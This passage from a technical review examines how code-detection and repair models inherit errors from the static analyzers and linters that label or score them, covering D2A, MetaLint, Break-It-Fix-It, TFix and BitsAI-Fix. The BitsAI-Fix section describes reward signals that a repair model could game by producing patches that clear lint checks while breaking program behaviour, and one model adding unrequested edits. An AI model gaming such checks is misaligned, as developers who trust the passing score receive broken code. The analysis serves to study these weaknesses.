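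D2A also overlapped little with the public record, with only 33 of its 1,585 commits from the two projects among the 1,506 fixes that people had reported. Most of this gap has no known cause, so it doesn't show that Infer misses nearly every reported vulnerability. Of the 1,473 reported fixes missing from D2A, 148 were too recent, the commit selector rejected 88, and D2A had classed 47 as not fixing a vulnerability. Le and Babar suspect that the other 1,190 dropped out for reasons such as failed Infer runs or the removal of duplicates, but they lacked the computing power to rerun the analysis and check.

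### What a student does with the wrong labels

Croft and colleagues tested how these errors affect a student. They trained LineVul, a vulnerability detector built on a language model for code, and held back the 70 examples they had checked. All 70 had positive labels in D2A, so every function the student flagged counted as correct under those labels. With the corrected labels, its precision fell by 80%, so about four in five of the functions it flagged were false alarms.

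Mislabeled functions made up 71% of the 70 examples and a slightly larger share of the functions the student flagged. That share would have been smaller if the student had corrected many of the wrong labels. The other datasets showed the same pattern. Precision fell by 50% on Big-Vul, where 46% of the checked labels were wrong, and by 29% on Devign, where 20% were. These samples are too small to show that the students flagged mislabeled code at a higher rate than correctly labeled code, but there is no sign that they corrected the errors. Croft and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 mislabeled D2A functions the student flagged, so we can't calculate an inheritance rate.

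The D2A student may have been repeating labels it had memorized. D2A contains many versions of the same code, and each distinct function has 57 near-copies on average. Croft and colleagues measured the effect with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses the numbers of true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

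A perfect detector has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and one that guesses at random has an MCC of about 0. On ordinary held-out data, the student's MCC was 0.774. After the team removed test functions with near-copies in the training data, its MCC fell to 0.141 and its recall fell from 63% to 5%. This means that on unfamiliar functions the student reproduced almost none of D2A's positive labels, whether or not those labels were correct.

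The test with corrected labels still contained the duplicates, so the student's false alarms there may come from having trained on nearly the same functions with the same wrong labels. Copying Infer's errors this way is different from learning a general rule that would spread them to new code.

D2A's labels also contradicted each other. Infer can raise the same warning on a function at many commits, but only a commit that changes the relevant lines can make the example positive. As a result, 47% of the entries had an exact copy with the opposite label. A model trained on all of these entries detected no vulnerabilities because it defaulted to the more common label, "not vulnerable". Croft and colleagues removed the conflicting negative entries before running the other D2A experiments.

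### Why noisy labels still improved the results

Le and Babar nevertheless found that D2A's labels could improve a vulnerability detector. On OpenSSL, adding them to human labels raised MCC by up to 22% and recall by up to 90% compared with training on human labels alone. These are relative gains in average scores across 36 combinations of text features and standard classifiers.

The test data contained no D2A labels. The vulnerable files came from publicly reported fixes, and Le and Babar had manually checked the files from any fix that changed more than one. The safe files came from commits that neither people nor D2A had identified as security fixes.

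| Project | Labels for vulnerable training files | Precision | Recall | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | Human | 0.833 | 0.374 | 0.530 |
| OpenSSL | D2A | 0.613 | 0.657 | 0.618 |
| OpenSSL | Both | 0.618 | 0.712 | 0.647 |
| FFmpeg | Human | 0.914 | 0.699 | 0.784 |
| FFmpeg | D2A | 0.881 | 0.510 | 0.649 |
| FFmpeg | Both | 0.888 | 0.747 | 0.801 |

OpenSSL had only 141 human-labeled vulnerable files, compared with 1,733 from D2A. Even if only 32% of the D2A files were truly vulnerable, that would be about 555 real examples, four times as many as the human labels. FFmpeg already had 1,441 human-labeled files, and adding D2A's 1,658 raised MCC by only 2% and recall by 7%.

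The extra detections in OpenSSL came with more false alarms. Each test set had about 28 vulnerable files. With human labels alone, the average detector found 10 or 11 of them and raised about 2 false alarms. With both kinds of labels, it found about 20 and raised about 12. Precision fell much less in FFmpeg, where D2A's labels were more accurate. We would expect this difference if students inherit some of the tool's false alarms, though the two projects also differ in other ways.

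The gains were smaller for the strongest detectors. When Le and Babar picked the combination of features and classifier that did best on separate validation data, adding D2A's labels raised MCC on OpenSSL by 7%, from 0.797 to 0.850, and recall by 22%, from 0.695 to 0.851.

Detectors trained only on D2A's positive labels found 66% of the vulnerable test files on average, although none of the reported OpenSSL fixes were in D2A. This doesn't necessarily mean they overcame D2A's blind spots, because they could have recognized files that developers often fix without recognizing the vulnerabilities themselves. To avoid including undiscovered vulnerabilities, Le and Babar removed every safe file that shared a name with a file from a security fix. They then divided the data at random, so versions of one file could appear in both training and test sets. D2A would help detectors recognize often-fixed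 files by supplying many more versions of them.

Testing on projects absent from the training data would help separate these explanations. Measuring inheritance would also require running Infer on the test files, because Le and Babar scored the students against human labels but not the tool.

### What noise reduction added

Le and Babar tried three ways of removing doubtful D2A labels before training. The best was confident learning, which trains a model on the human-labeled data and drops the D2A files that this model rates most likely safe. It kept 36% of the D2A files from OpenSSL and 60% from FFmpeg. Average MCC across the two projects rose by a further 5%, both for detectors trained on D2A labels alone and for those trained on D2A and human labels together. For OpenSSL detectors trained on both kinds of label, precision rose by 29% and recall fell by 15%.

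However, when Le and Babar checked samples of the files, they found that the method had barely separated right labels from wrong ones. In OpenSSL, 18% of the files it kept were truly vulnerable, compared with 15% of those it removed. In FFmpeg, it did slightly worse than chance, since 60% of the files it kept were truly vulnerable, compared with 69% of those it removed.

The improvement may therefore have little to do with cleaner labels. Confident learning kept the D2A files that looked most like the human-labeled vulnerable files, and the vulnerable files in the test data came from the same set. Many of the real vulnerabilities it removed were rare or depended on code in another file, and these might have taught the detector something new.

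### Training on known bugs instead

A bug detector that isn't trained on an analyzer's warnings can't inherit the analyzer's errors from them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) built such a detector for Java in *Learning a Static Bug Finder from Data*. They took bugs from existing databases, used the bug reports to identify each bug's type, and labeled the lines developers changed in the fix as buggy. They then trained a neural network on graphs of how each program runs and how data moves through it.

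They compared it with four analyzers on 75 known null pointer bugs, in which a program tries to use an object that doesn't exist. None of the training data came from the projects in this comparison.

| Detector | Known bugs found | Other warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on known bugs | 21 of 75 | 2,176 |
| Pinpoint | 7 of 75 | 2,628 |
| Infer | 4 of 58 | 1,004 |
| SpotBugs | 1 of 75 | 133 |
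| BugPicker | 0 of 75 | 79 |

Infer's total is lower because it could not compile some of the projects. The network found every bug the analyzers found, plus 11 that they all missed. About 99% of its warnings did not match a known bug, though some of these may have pointed to real bugs outside the list. Wang and colleagues also ran their detectors on 17 popular projects and found 50 new bugs of two types. Developers had fixed or confirmed at least ten of them by the time of the paper.

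The network had its own blind spots. It often missed bugs in which the program set a value to null far from where it used that value, and it did poorly on large programs. A follow-up, *Learning Semantic Program Embeddings with Graph Interval Neural Network* (2020), again found its detector notably more precise than Infer but described the comparison as preliminary.

These results show that a detector trained on labels from a source other than Infer can find bugs that Infer misses. Wang and colleagues didn't train the same network on Infer's warnings, so the results don't show that doing so would have made it miss those bugs.

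### How much analyzers miss in 2026

The blind spots a student could inherit are still large. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) tested CodeQL and Semgrep on 1,080 Python samples written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for 108 programming tasks. Each task was designed to invite a specific security weakness. One reviewer checked every sample for that weakness and a second checked 108 of them, with very high agreement. The reviewers found the weakness in 39% of the samples.

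CodeQL detected 34% of the vulnerable samples, and 67% of its alerts were correct. Semgrep detected 54%, and 52% of its alerts were correct. Semgrep classed 60% of all samples as secure, close to the reviewers' 61%, but only because its misses and false alarms nearly balanced out. Firouzi and Ghafari report that CodeQL's classifications matched the reviewers' on 61% of samples and Semgrep's on 65%, but the rates calculated from the precision and recall figures are about 68% and 63%.

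One of the missed weaknesses shows that code can satisfy a pattern rule without being safe. A program checked web addresses against a pattern so that it would redirect users only to a trusted site. An attacker could pass the check by putting the trusted site's name before an @ sign and the malicious site's name after it. GPT-4o often produced this code as a secure solution, and neither analyzer flagged it.

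The rates could differ on ordinary software or in other languages. The tasks targeted known weaknesses, all the samples came from one model, and the reviewers looked only for the intended weakness.

Researchers still rely heavily on static analyzers. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine studies of code generation published in 2025 and found that eight used these tools to evaluate the code. Four of the eight did so without any manual inspection. Among the datasets the review lists for that year's work on vulnerability detection, Big-Vul and Devign were the most common, and D2A does not appear.

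If someone used CodeQL to label the 1,080 samples as training data, it would label about 870 "clean", and nearly a third of those would contain the weakness the reviewers had looked for. Adding Semgrep and counting a sample as vulnerable whenever either tool flagged it would help, but about 42% of the vulnerable samples would still be labeled "clean".

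## Models trained on linter findings and tested on rules the linter lacks

The networks trained on Error Prone's warnings each predicted one kind of warning, so none could report a problem that Error Prone has no rule for. Naik, Baghel and colleagues (2025), in *MetaLint*, tested whether models trained on linter output can get past that limit. They trained small language models on violations that linters had found, then gave the models coding practices that the researchers say linters cannot detect. The figures below come from the 2026 version of the paper.

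After training, the main student flagged 70% of the files that broke a hard practice, up from 17%. But each prompt described the practice in words, so the student may have relied on its earlier training in Python rather than on anything it learned from the linter.

### How the training works

Each training prompt in MetaLint contains Ruff's documentation for one rule, including a definition, a reason and a code sample, followed by a source file with numbered lines. The student must list every line that breaks this rule and ignore all other problems. If no line breaks the rule, it must answer "NO VIOLATIONS FOUND".

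Naik and colleagues ran the linter Ruff on Python files from public repositories and used its output as the target answers. They built about 53,000 examples covering 50 rules, with roughly three clean files for every file that contained a violation.

Each prompt covers a single rule, as each Error Prone network covered a single warning, so code is never labeled clean with respect to a practice that Ruff has no rule for. Labels are wrong only where Ruff misses a violation of one of the 50 rules.

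Training has two stages. The first is ordinary supervised training on Ruff's answers. In the second, the student generates five answers to each prompt, and a program scores each answer against Ruff's. If P is the set of lines that the student flagged and L is the set that Ruff flagged, the score is

F1 = 2|P ∩ L| / (|P| + |L|)

When two answers to the same prompt differ by more than 0.2, they become a training pair. A method called direct preference optimization then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, by maximizing

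log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the better answer and y₂ the worse one. π is the student in training, π₀ is the student after the first stage, and σ is the logistic function. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how closely π stays to π₀.

The main student was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters that can either answer directly or write out its reasoning first. Naik and colleagues trained a version for each mode. For the reasoning version, the first stage of training used the model's own reasoning, but only where that reasoning had produced exactly the same answer as Ruff.

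### An easy rule and a hard one

One of the 50 training rules is Astral's *strip-with-multi-characters (B005)*. Python's "strip" methods remove any of the characters they are given, in any order, but programmers often expect them to remove a whole word. Stripping ".txt" from the end of "budget.txt" gives "budge", because it also removes the final "t" of "budget". A linter can find these suspicious calls by looking at each call alone.

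The hard practices come from Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs), documents that propose changes to the language. PEP 506 recommends the "secrets" module over the "random" module for anything related to security. "random.choice" is fine for picking a color in a game but unsafe for generating a password, so a checker has to work out what the code is for.

Naik and colleagues built a test set from 15 such practices. They wrote search patterns to find candidate files, and two annotators marked the lines that broke each practice. A third annotator repeated all the work without seeing the first labels. Cohen's kappa was 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. All three annotators were co-authors, but none had worked on the training experiments.

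The final set has 536 pairs of a file and a practice, and in 279 of them the file violates the practice. The clean examples use files that the team had collected for other practices.

### New rules from the same linter

Before testing the student models on the hard practices, Naik and colleagues tested them on 50 Ruff rules, only five of which were in the training set. Some of the other 45 closely resembled training rules, while others, such as the rules on missing type annotations, had no counterpart in the training set. The table gives precision and recall for the version that answers directly.

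| Ruff rules | Untrained | After supervised stage | After preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training set | 45% / 14% | 93% / 75% | 72% / 100% |
| Similar to training rules | 58% / 24% | 89% / 24% | 76% / 80% |
| Unlike training rules | 54% / 29% | 72% / 27% | 75% / 81% |

Supervised training greatly improved recall on the rules in the training set but did not improve it on rules outside the set. Nearly all the gain on those rules came from preference training. Naik and colleagues conclude that supervised training tends to make models memorize rules, while preference training makes them generalize.

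Part of that gain comes from the student flagging more code. The main student's preference training used only 5% of the available data from clean files. Training with none of that data gave 96% recall and 63% precision over all 50 rules, while training with all of it gave 42% recall and 86% precision. But the student also got much better at finding the right lines, which flagging more files at random would not achieve. Its F1 for line numbers rose from 0.30 after the supervised stage to 0.66 after the preference stage.

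Memorization doesn't explain the reasoning version's results as well. On rules unlike those in training, the supervised stage alone raised its recall from 68% to 82% and also raised its precision.

Naik and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Java. They trained Llama 3.2-3B on 269 rules from the linter PMD and tested it on 15 patterns that mark old or new features of the language. Recall rose from 1% to 83%, but precision was only 49%. They describe this test set as nearly balanced, so flagging every file would have given a precision of around 50%. The F1 for line numbers is better evidence of transfer, and it rose from almost zero to 0.37. Training on the 15 patterns and testing on PMD's rules worked less well, with an F1 of 0.10 for line numbers. PMD has many more rules, and its descriptions are vaguer.

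All of these tests use the output of a linter or pattern matcher as the correct answer, so they measure how closely the student matches a tool on rules the student didn't train on. Only the hard set has independent reference labels.

### Results on the hard practices

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 for files | F1 for lines | Clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B, direct answers** | | | | | |
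| Untrained | 53% | 17% | 0.26 | 0.09 | Not reported |
| After supervised stage | 43% | 8% | 0.14 | 0.03 | Not reported |
| After preference stage | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.25 | 24.5% |
| **Qwen3-4B, with reasoning** | | | | | |
| Untrained | 82% | 40% | 0.54 | 0.19 | Not reported |
| After supervised stage | 76% | 37% | 0.50 | 0.19 | Not reported |
| After preference stage | 93% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5.1% |
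| **Larger models from 2024 and 2025** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 94% | 56% | 0.70 | 0.35 | 3.9% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 58% | 0.71 | 0.27 | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 68% | 0.77 | 0.38 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 57% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 8.2% |

Supervised training on Ruff's answers halved the direct version's recall on the hard practices. This is the closest the study comes to showing an inherited coverage gap. No training example labeled a hard practice clean, but about three quarters of the target answers were "NO VIOLATIONS FOUND", and the model probably learned to give that answer when a rule was unfamiliar. The preference stage then raised recall above its level before supervised training.

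After both stages, the direct version of the student had the highest recall of any model tested and an F1 of 0.70, close to o3-mini's. However, 52% of the examples contain a violation, so a program that flagged every file would have an F1 of about 0.68, barely lower than the student's. The student flagged about a quarter of the clean files. Combining its recall with these false alarms gives an overall accuracy of roughly 73%, compared with 79% for GPT-4o and 52% for flagging everything. So the student did learn to distinguish good files from bad ones, but its F1 makes it look closer to the larger models than it is.

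The rise in precision from 53% to 70% is also doubtful. Precision is an average over the 15 practices, and a practice on which a model raises no alarms seems to count as zero. One small model that almost always answered "NO VIOLATIONS FOUND" scored 6.67%, or one fifteenth. The untrained student raised few alarms, so its average probably understates how often those alarms were right.

The direct version flagged 70% of the files with violations but only 19% of the violating lines, on average. A file counts as detected even if every line the student flagged in it is wrong. Naik and colleagues examined 50 such cases. In 46%, the student had picked a line that looked plausible but wasn't a violation, and in 28% the choice seemed random.

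The direct version's improvement over the untrained model was statistically significant for both files and lines. The reasoning version's improvement was significant only for lines after correction for multiple comparisons. Training Llama 3.2-3B on the same Ruff data raised its recall from 21% to 56% but lowered its precision from 70% to 64%.

### Prior knowledge or an extended linter

The untrained model received the same descriptions of the hard practices, so the training clearly added something, though exactly what is uncertain. The proposals are public documents, and Naik and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen them before. Turning on reasoning, without any linter training, raised Qwen3-4B's recall from 17% to 40% and its F1 from 0.26 to 0.54. Much of the ability was therefore already in the model, and training on Ruff's findings may mostly have taught it to check a file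 against a written rule and report what it found.

Naik and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the rule descriptions by training Qwen3-4B on the same Ruff examples, with every description replaced by a general request to find code quality issues. This model scored zero on the hard set, and they conclude that the descriptions make the transfer possible.

The control can't support that conclusion. Its answers counted only if they named the right proposal number, which neither its prompts nor its training had given it, so it could have flagged every bad line and still scored zero. It also went through only the supervised stage of training, so the fair comparison is with MetaLint's score of 0.14 after that stage, not its final 0.70. Scoring the control on line numbers after both stages would show whether a model trained on Ruff's findings notices hard violations without being given descriptions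 of them. If it did, that would be much stronger evidence that it had extended the linter.

In a second comparison, researchers could isolate the linter's contribution by training the same model in the same two stages on a checking task unrelated to linting, such as finding sentences that break a written style guide, with the same proportion of clean examples. If that model improved as much on the hard practices as the one trained on Ruff's findings, it would suggest that the findings gave the student practice at checking but taught it little about code. The paper doesn't include this comparison or test invented coding rules, which no model could know from pretraining.

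The team removed the code samples from the prompts and kept the written descriptions. The direct version's F1 barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.72, while the reasoning version's fell from 0.65 to 0.56. The direct version can evidently work from the descriptions alone, but we can't tell from this where it learned to do so.

### How far the hard practices lie beyond Ruff

Naik and colleagues say the violations in their test set are outside Ruff's scope, but they don't report a score for Ruff. At least two of the practices overlap with existing rules.

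*PEP 616* (Sweeney, 2020) proposed string methods that remove an exact prefix or suffix, to replace error-prone manual slicing. Ruff already has a rule for this, Astral's *slice-to-remove-prefix-or-suffix (FURB188)*, which flags code that checks how a string begins or ends and then slices that part off. The test set's example of a PEP 616 violation has the same form. Astral's documentation for the easy rule B005 also recommends the new methods. MetaLint's training prompts include such explanations, so the student was probably trained on that advice.

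The relevant rule for PEP 506 in Astral's linter, Ruff, is *suspicious-non-cryptographic-random-usage (S311)*. According to Ruff's source code, the rule matches calls such as "random.choice" by name, whatever their purpose. It would therefore catch an unsafe password generator but also flag a dice game, and the second result is a false alarm rather than a gap in coverage.

The test set is unlikely to expose this weakness, because its clean files come from the searches for other practices, and most of those files presumably don't use the "random" module. A student could do well by flagging every use of "random.choice", without judging what the code is for.

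Neither of these two rules was among the 50 in the training set, so the student still had to handle practices for which it had no labels. But the labels were missing because of which rules were selected for training, not because Ruff lacked the rules. Running Ruff with all its rules on the 536 examples would show how many of the other practices it can also detect.

### Errors in Ruff's own labels

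Naik and colleagues treat Ruff's line numbers as correct and report no check of them, but some are certainly wrong. The training and test sets both include Astral's *commented-out-code (ERA001)*, a rule that looks for old code a programmer has turned into a comment. According to its documentation, the rule is prone to false alarms on ordinary comments that resemble code. A student that copied those false alarms would score higher on the Ruff test.

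Rule B005, which Astral describes as a heuristic, has its own blind spot because it flags a multi-character string only if a character repeats. It catches an attempt to strip ".txt", which contains two t's, but misses the same mistake with ".csv". A file whose only such call strips ".csv" is labeled "NO VIOLATIONS FOUND", even though the definition in the prompt covers that call.

This conflict between the description and the label would make a good test of inheritance. A student that has inherited Ruff's blind spot will not flag the ".csv" call, even though the description covers it. Hand-labeling a few hundred such calls, and a similar number of comments that resemble code, would be enough to calculate an inheritance rate for each rule.

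## Repair models trained on rule-made errors or judged by linters

MetaLint's students only report problems. A repair model also has to rewrite the code, so it needs pairs of broken and corrected programs to train on, and such pairs are scarce. To get around the shortage, researchers have written rules that break working code, used a linter to select human fixes, and used a linter to score a model's fixes.

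The clearest evidence concerns training on rule-made errors. A model trained this way repaired 62% of real syntax errors, and further training that drew on real errors raised this to about 90%. The evidence on linters as filters and judges is weaker because most experiments also used the linter to measure success.

### Errors that random edits rarely produce

In *Break-It-Fix-It*, Yasunaga and Liang (2021) trained a model to repair syntax errors in Python code. They collected 3 million short snippets from GitHub and used Python's parser to check whether each one followed the language's grammar. The parser rejected about 38,000. They kept 15,000 of these for testing and 23,000 for training.

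None of the rejected snippets came with a corrected version. Yasunaga and Liang therefore took 2.6 million snippets that did parse and damaged each one eight times, dropping, inserting or replacing one to three tokens at random. They then trained a model, the fixer, to restore the originals. Every target in this data was correct, yet the fixer repaired only 62.0% of the real broken snippets in the test set. A repair counted if the result parsed and differed from the input by fewer than five tokens.

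| Error in the real code | Test snippets | Repaired after random damage only | Repaired after the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing colon | 663 | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Missing comma, one-line list | 694 | 95.4% | 98.3% |
| Missing comma, multi-line list | 451 | 88.9% | 94.9% |
| Unclosed parenthesis, nested | 3,014 | 85.8% | 93.8% |
| Missing indent | 4,311 | 46.4% | 85.3% |
| Unexpected indent | 1,966 | 24.6% | 88.4% |
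| Extra pair of parentheses | 698 | 13.8% | 89.4% |
| All errors | 15,055 | 62.0% | 90.5% |

Deleting one character can leave a colon missing, so random damage often produces this error. Adding an extra pair of parentheses takes two insertions in the right places, which almost never happens by chance. Many indentation errors also require a matched pair of edits. Indentation errors made up 42% of the test set but about two thirds of the fixer's failures.

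Random edits also put common errors in unusual places. In the GitHub data, programmers left parentheses unclosed about ten times as often in nested expressions as elsewhere, while random deletion doesn't concentrate errors there. The fixer repaired 92.5% of unclosed parentheses outside nested expressions and 85.8% of those inside them.

Training the fixer on more randomly damaged code didn't help. When Yasunaga and Liang continued for as many rounds as the full method uses, the fixer still repaired only about 63% of the test set.

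### One round of Break-It-Fix-It

The full method uses the parser to check repairs, which a parser can do without being able to produce them. Let f be the fixer, and let c(x) be 1 if the parser accepts x and 0 if it doesn't. Each round has four steps.

1. The fixer tries to repair the 23,000 real broken snippets. If the parser accepts the repair f(x) of a snippet x, the two become a training pair.
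2. Another model, the breaker b, trains on these pairs in reverse and learns to turn working code into code with realistic errors.
3. The breaker damages working snippets. If the parser rejects the damaged version b(y) of a snippet y, the two become a training pair.
4. The fixer trains on both sets of pairs:

{(x, f(x)) : c(f(x)) = 1} ∪ {(b(y), y) : c(b(y)) = 0}

The fixer repaired 88.0% of the test set after one round and 90.5% after two, 28.5 points more than at the start. The network stayed the same size throughout, so its early failures on indentation and extra parentheses came mainly from the training data rather than the difficulty of the errors.

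The loop could start because the initial fixer already repaired a few errors of each kind. If it had never removed an extra pair of parentheses, the first step would have produced no real training pairs for that error.

Yasunaga and Liang also removed parts of the method to measure what each one contributed.

| Version of the method | Test snippets repaired |
|---|---|
| Full method | 90.5% |
| Without the breaker | 88.6% |
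| Fixer not trained on real broken code | 84.6% |
| Without the parser's checks | 84.0% |
| Without real broken code or checks | 80.1% |
| Random damage only | 62.0% |

Without the parser's checks, the fixer also trains on its own failed repairs. If it did as well on the training snippets as on the test set, about 38% of the first round's repairs would be failures. Despite training on these failures, the final fixer still repaired 84.0% of the test set, but filtering them out raised that by 6.5 points.

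The 84.6% understates the value of real errors, because the breaker in that version still learned from real broken code and so produced damage that resembled real mistakes. A small number of real errors was enough for most of the gain. The full method reached 86.7% with 2,300 real snippets instead of 23,000.

However, the parser also has a blind spot, because it checks grammar but not meaning. Indentation in Python determines which lines belong to an "if" statement, so a repair can parse and still move a line into the wrong branch. Yasunaga and Liang acknowledge that they could not automatically check whether a repair preserved meaning, and they relied on the five-token limit to keep changes small. The 90.5% is therefore an upper bound on correct repairs, and the largest gains came on indentation errors, where this weakness matters most.

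### Better corruption rules

Careful rules can imitate human mistakes better than random edits do. Yasunaga and Liang also tested their method on C programs by students in an introductory course. They started with an earlier model, DrRepair, trained on programs that its designers had corrupted to imitate common mistakes such as typos and wrong types. DrRepair repaired 66.1% of the students' programs. Two rounds of the loop raised this to 71.7%, so even rules that experts had written to resemble real errors missed some of them.

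Other researchers have written corruption rules for bugs other than syntax errors. *RAP-Gen* (Wang, Joty and colleagues, 2023) trained a Java repair model on about 830,000 pairs of buggy and correct code that an earlier team had created with 16 such rules. When given each bug's location, the model fixed 125 of 818 real bugs. It may have missed the others for reasons unrelated to the rules.

RAP-Gen looks up a similar past fix and adds it to the model's input. Wang and colleagues took 39 bugs that the model could fix only with such an example, and tested the model on them using examples from one rule's data at a time. In the older half of the benchmark, examples from many different rules worked for most of the bugs. In the newer half, the model could fix some bugs only with examples from a few rules. Leaving out a rule could therefore make the model unable to fix certain bugs, though nobody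 tested this by retraining the model without one.

### Fixes that make the warning disappear

Pairs taken from human fixes contain real errors, but someone has to find the fixes among millions of code changes. For *TFix*, Berabi, He and colleagues (2021) found them with ESLint, a popular JavaScript linter. They collected about 105,000 pairs, covering 52 types of error, from GitHub commits in which a developer's change had removed an ESLint error. They fine-tuned T5, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, to produce the fixed code. The fine-tuned model removed the error in 67% of test cases.

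This filter restricts the data to faults that ESLint detects. According to eth-sri's *TFix* code repository, a different version or configuration of ESLint can report different bugs.

Within those limits, the filter accepts any change that removes the error. Suppose a line calls a function that the programmer forgot to import. Importing the function removes ESLint's error about an undefined name, and so does deleting the line. Both changes would pass, although only the import lets the program work as intended.

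Wang and colleagues analyzed the fixes in TFix's data. In 47.9% of them, the developer only deleted code, and in about 23% the developer simply removed the flagged line. Deletion is often the right fix, since ESLint flags leftover "debugger" statements and code that can never run, both of which are usually removed. The counts don't distinguish these cases from those where the developer deleted something useful.

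The models did not amplify developers' tendency to delete only the flagged line. Developers did this in 2,381 of the 10,465 test cases, compared with 1,922 for RAP-Gen and 1,882 for TFix's original model. In 97% of the cases where RAP-Gen deleted the line, the developer had done the same, though that doesn't prove that deleting it was right.

The scoring of these models has the same weakness as the filter. Under the "error removal" measure, a fix succeeds if ESLint no longer reports the error and reports no new one. RAP-Gen scored 78.8% on this measure for the 6,793 cases that Wang and colleagues could check. It matched the developer's fix exactly in 54.2% of the full test set. They attribute its large gain in error removal over the original model to a wider variety of good fixes. Some of the difference between the two measures certainly comes from valid fixes that differ from the developer's,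 but error removal would also count a harmful deletion as a success.

Wang and colleagues don't compare the models with a useful simple control: a program that always deletes the flagged line. That program would match the developer's fix in about 23% of test cases. If it scored 60% or 70% on error removal, the models' scores would look much less impressive.

### A linter as both reward and exam

*BitsAI-Fix* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Chinese technology company ByteDance that repairs 198 types of lint error in Go, the company's main programming language. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. The model writes eight patches for each problem, a linter scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring patches more likely.

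For most of the training examples, the score was

r = 0.3 × (the code compiles) + 0.7 × (the lint error is gone) − penalties

where each condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The 0.7 was available only if the code compiled. The model lost 0.1 for each badly formatted edit, each edit that the program could not apply, and each edit beyond the one expected per error.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy almost the same way, as the share of patches that compiled and passed the original lint scan. Their test set had 2,271 examples.

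| Model | Passed both checks | Made more edits than there were errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, untrained | 53.8% | 10.0% |
| After supervised training | 65.5% | 9.3% |
| After reinforcement learning, pass/fail score | 82.8% | 6.2% |
| With partial credit for compiling | 84.0% | 7.6% |
| With partial credit and a penalty for extra edits | 84.7% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, for comparison | 73.2% | 12.2% |

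Neither the score nor the test checks whether the program still does its job. A patch could delete a necessary step, return the wrong value or skip an error, and still get the highest score. To avoid building whole projects, the team had a language model simulate the outside packages that the code relied on, so a patch might pass the compilation check but fail to compile against the real packages.

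Li and colleagues admit that training on this score favors patches that merely pass the checks over patches that are correct. They say this limits how good the model can become, and they added several safeguards.

About 4,000 of the 20,000 training examples were patches that developers had committed, which were collected after a small launch inside the company. On these examples, the 0.7 depended on how closely the model's patch resembled the developer's, so clearing the warning was no longer enough to earn it.

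The penalty for extra edits discourages needless changes, but it counts edits and ignores their size, so one large edit could still rewrite too much. In one of the team's examples, the model was asked to fix a possible integer overflow, but it also reworded an error message and added a "return" statement, which could change what the program did after a failed conversion. The developer rejected the patch. Li and colleagues then restricted edits to the places the linter had flagged.

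Senior engineers also judged fixes from the live system by hand. The share they considered correct rose from 73.7% to 84.8% over the weeks when the team retrained the model on developers' patches. This is the study's best evidence about the linter's blind spot, because the live system shows developers only patches that pass a new lint scan. If the engineers judged only patches that had passed that scan, about 26% of them were wrong at first and about 15% later. The paper doesn't specify how the team chose the patches to judge.

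Running the program is a stronger safeguard. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a 2026 survey, recommends test execution as the main reward for program repair whenever tests are available, with other signals only as supplements. Li and colleagues used compilation and linting because tests were hard to run at the scale of ByteDance's projects.

### Training on an autofixer's output

The most direct way to train a repair model on a tool's output would be to run a command such as `eslint --fix` or `ruff --fix` on many files and use the results as targets. No published study appears to have done this and then checked which of the autofixer's gaps the model inherited.

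*Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (2024) introduces LintSeq, a method that uses a linter to help split finished programs into sequences of edits for training. But the edits rebuild code that people wrote, so the training targets do not include an autofixer's corrections.

*LintEval* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested autofixers on short C++, Python and Java programs that had each passed between 50 and 200 test cases. Afterwards, only 76.3% of the programs still passed, and linter alerts in those programs had fallen by just 25.9%.

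The 25.9% partly reflects a mismatch between tools. For Python, the team used Pylint to find problems but Ruff to fix them. For Java, it used PMD to find problems, but the fixer, google-java-format, could change only formatting. Each autofixer would probably do better on problems found by a matching linter. The mismatch is a weaker explanation for the broken programs, since the tests don't depend on which linter found the problem.

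A model trained on an autofixer's output could inherit two kinds of failure. When the autofixer has no fix for a problem, it returns the code unchanged. If the dataset includes that file, the model is trained to leave the problem in place, even when it is identified in the prompt. When a fix breaks a program, the broken version becomes the training target.

LintEval's programs would make a good test bed for this because their test cases provide reference labels. Researchers could train a model on Ruff's fixes, then test it on other programs that Ruff breaks and on alerts that Ruff doesn't fix. Models without such training behave quite differently from autofixers. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed a net 90.4% of alerts in the programs that still passed their tests, but only 68.3% of its programs passed. Training it on an autofixer's output might lead it to break fewer programs but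 also remove fewer alerts.

### Replit's decision to leave out automatic fixes

In *Building LLMs for Code Repair* (2024), engineers at Replit, which runs an online programming environment, describe training a 7-billion-parameter model to fix the errors that Python tools report while people write code. They took the opposite approach and left out every error for which the tools already offered an automatic fix, because the product would always use that fix.

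This excluded few errors, since only about 10% of the error messages in Python projects came with a fix. The engineers also left out stylistic rules, such as the limit on line length. The autofixers had no fix for any of the remaining errors, so the training data could not include their bad fixes, and the model could not learn to leave code unchanged wherever they offered no fix.

The engineers used large language models to write the target fixes and another language model check to filter out bad ones. They had considered users' own corrections but found them noisier. A model trained on these fixes can therefore inherit the language models' mistakes. It also depends on rule-based tools to find the errors, so a problem that neither Ruff nor Pyright (a type checker for Python) reports never becomes a training example.

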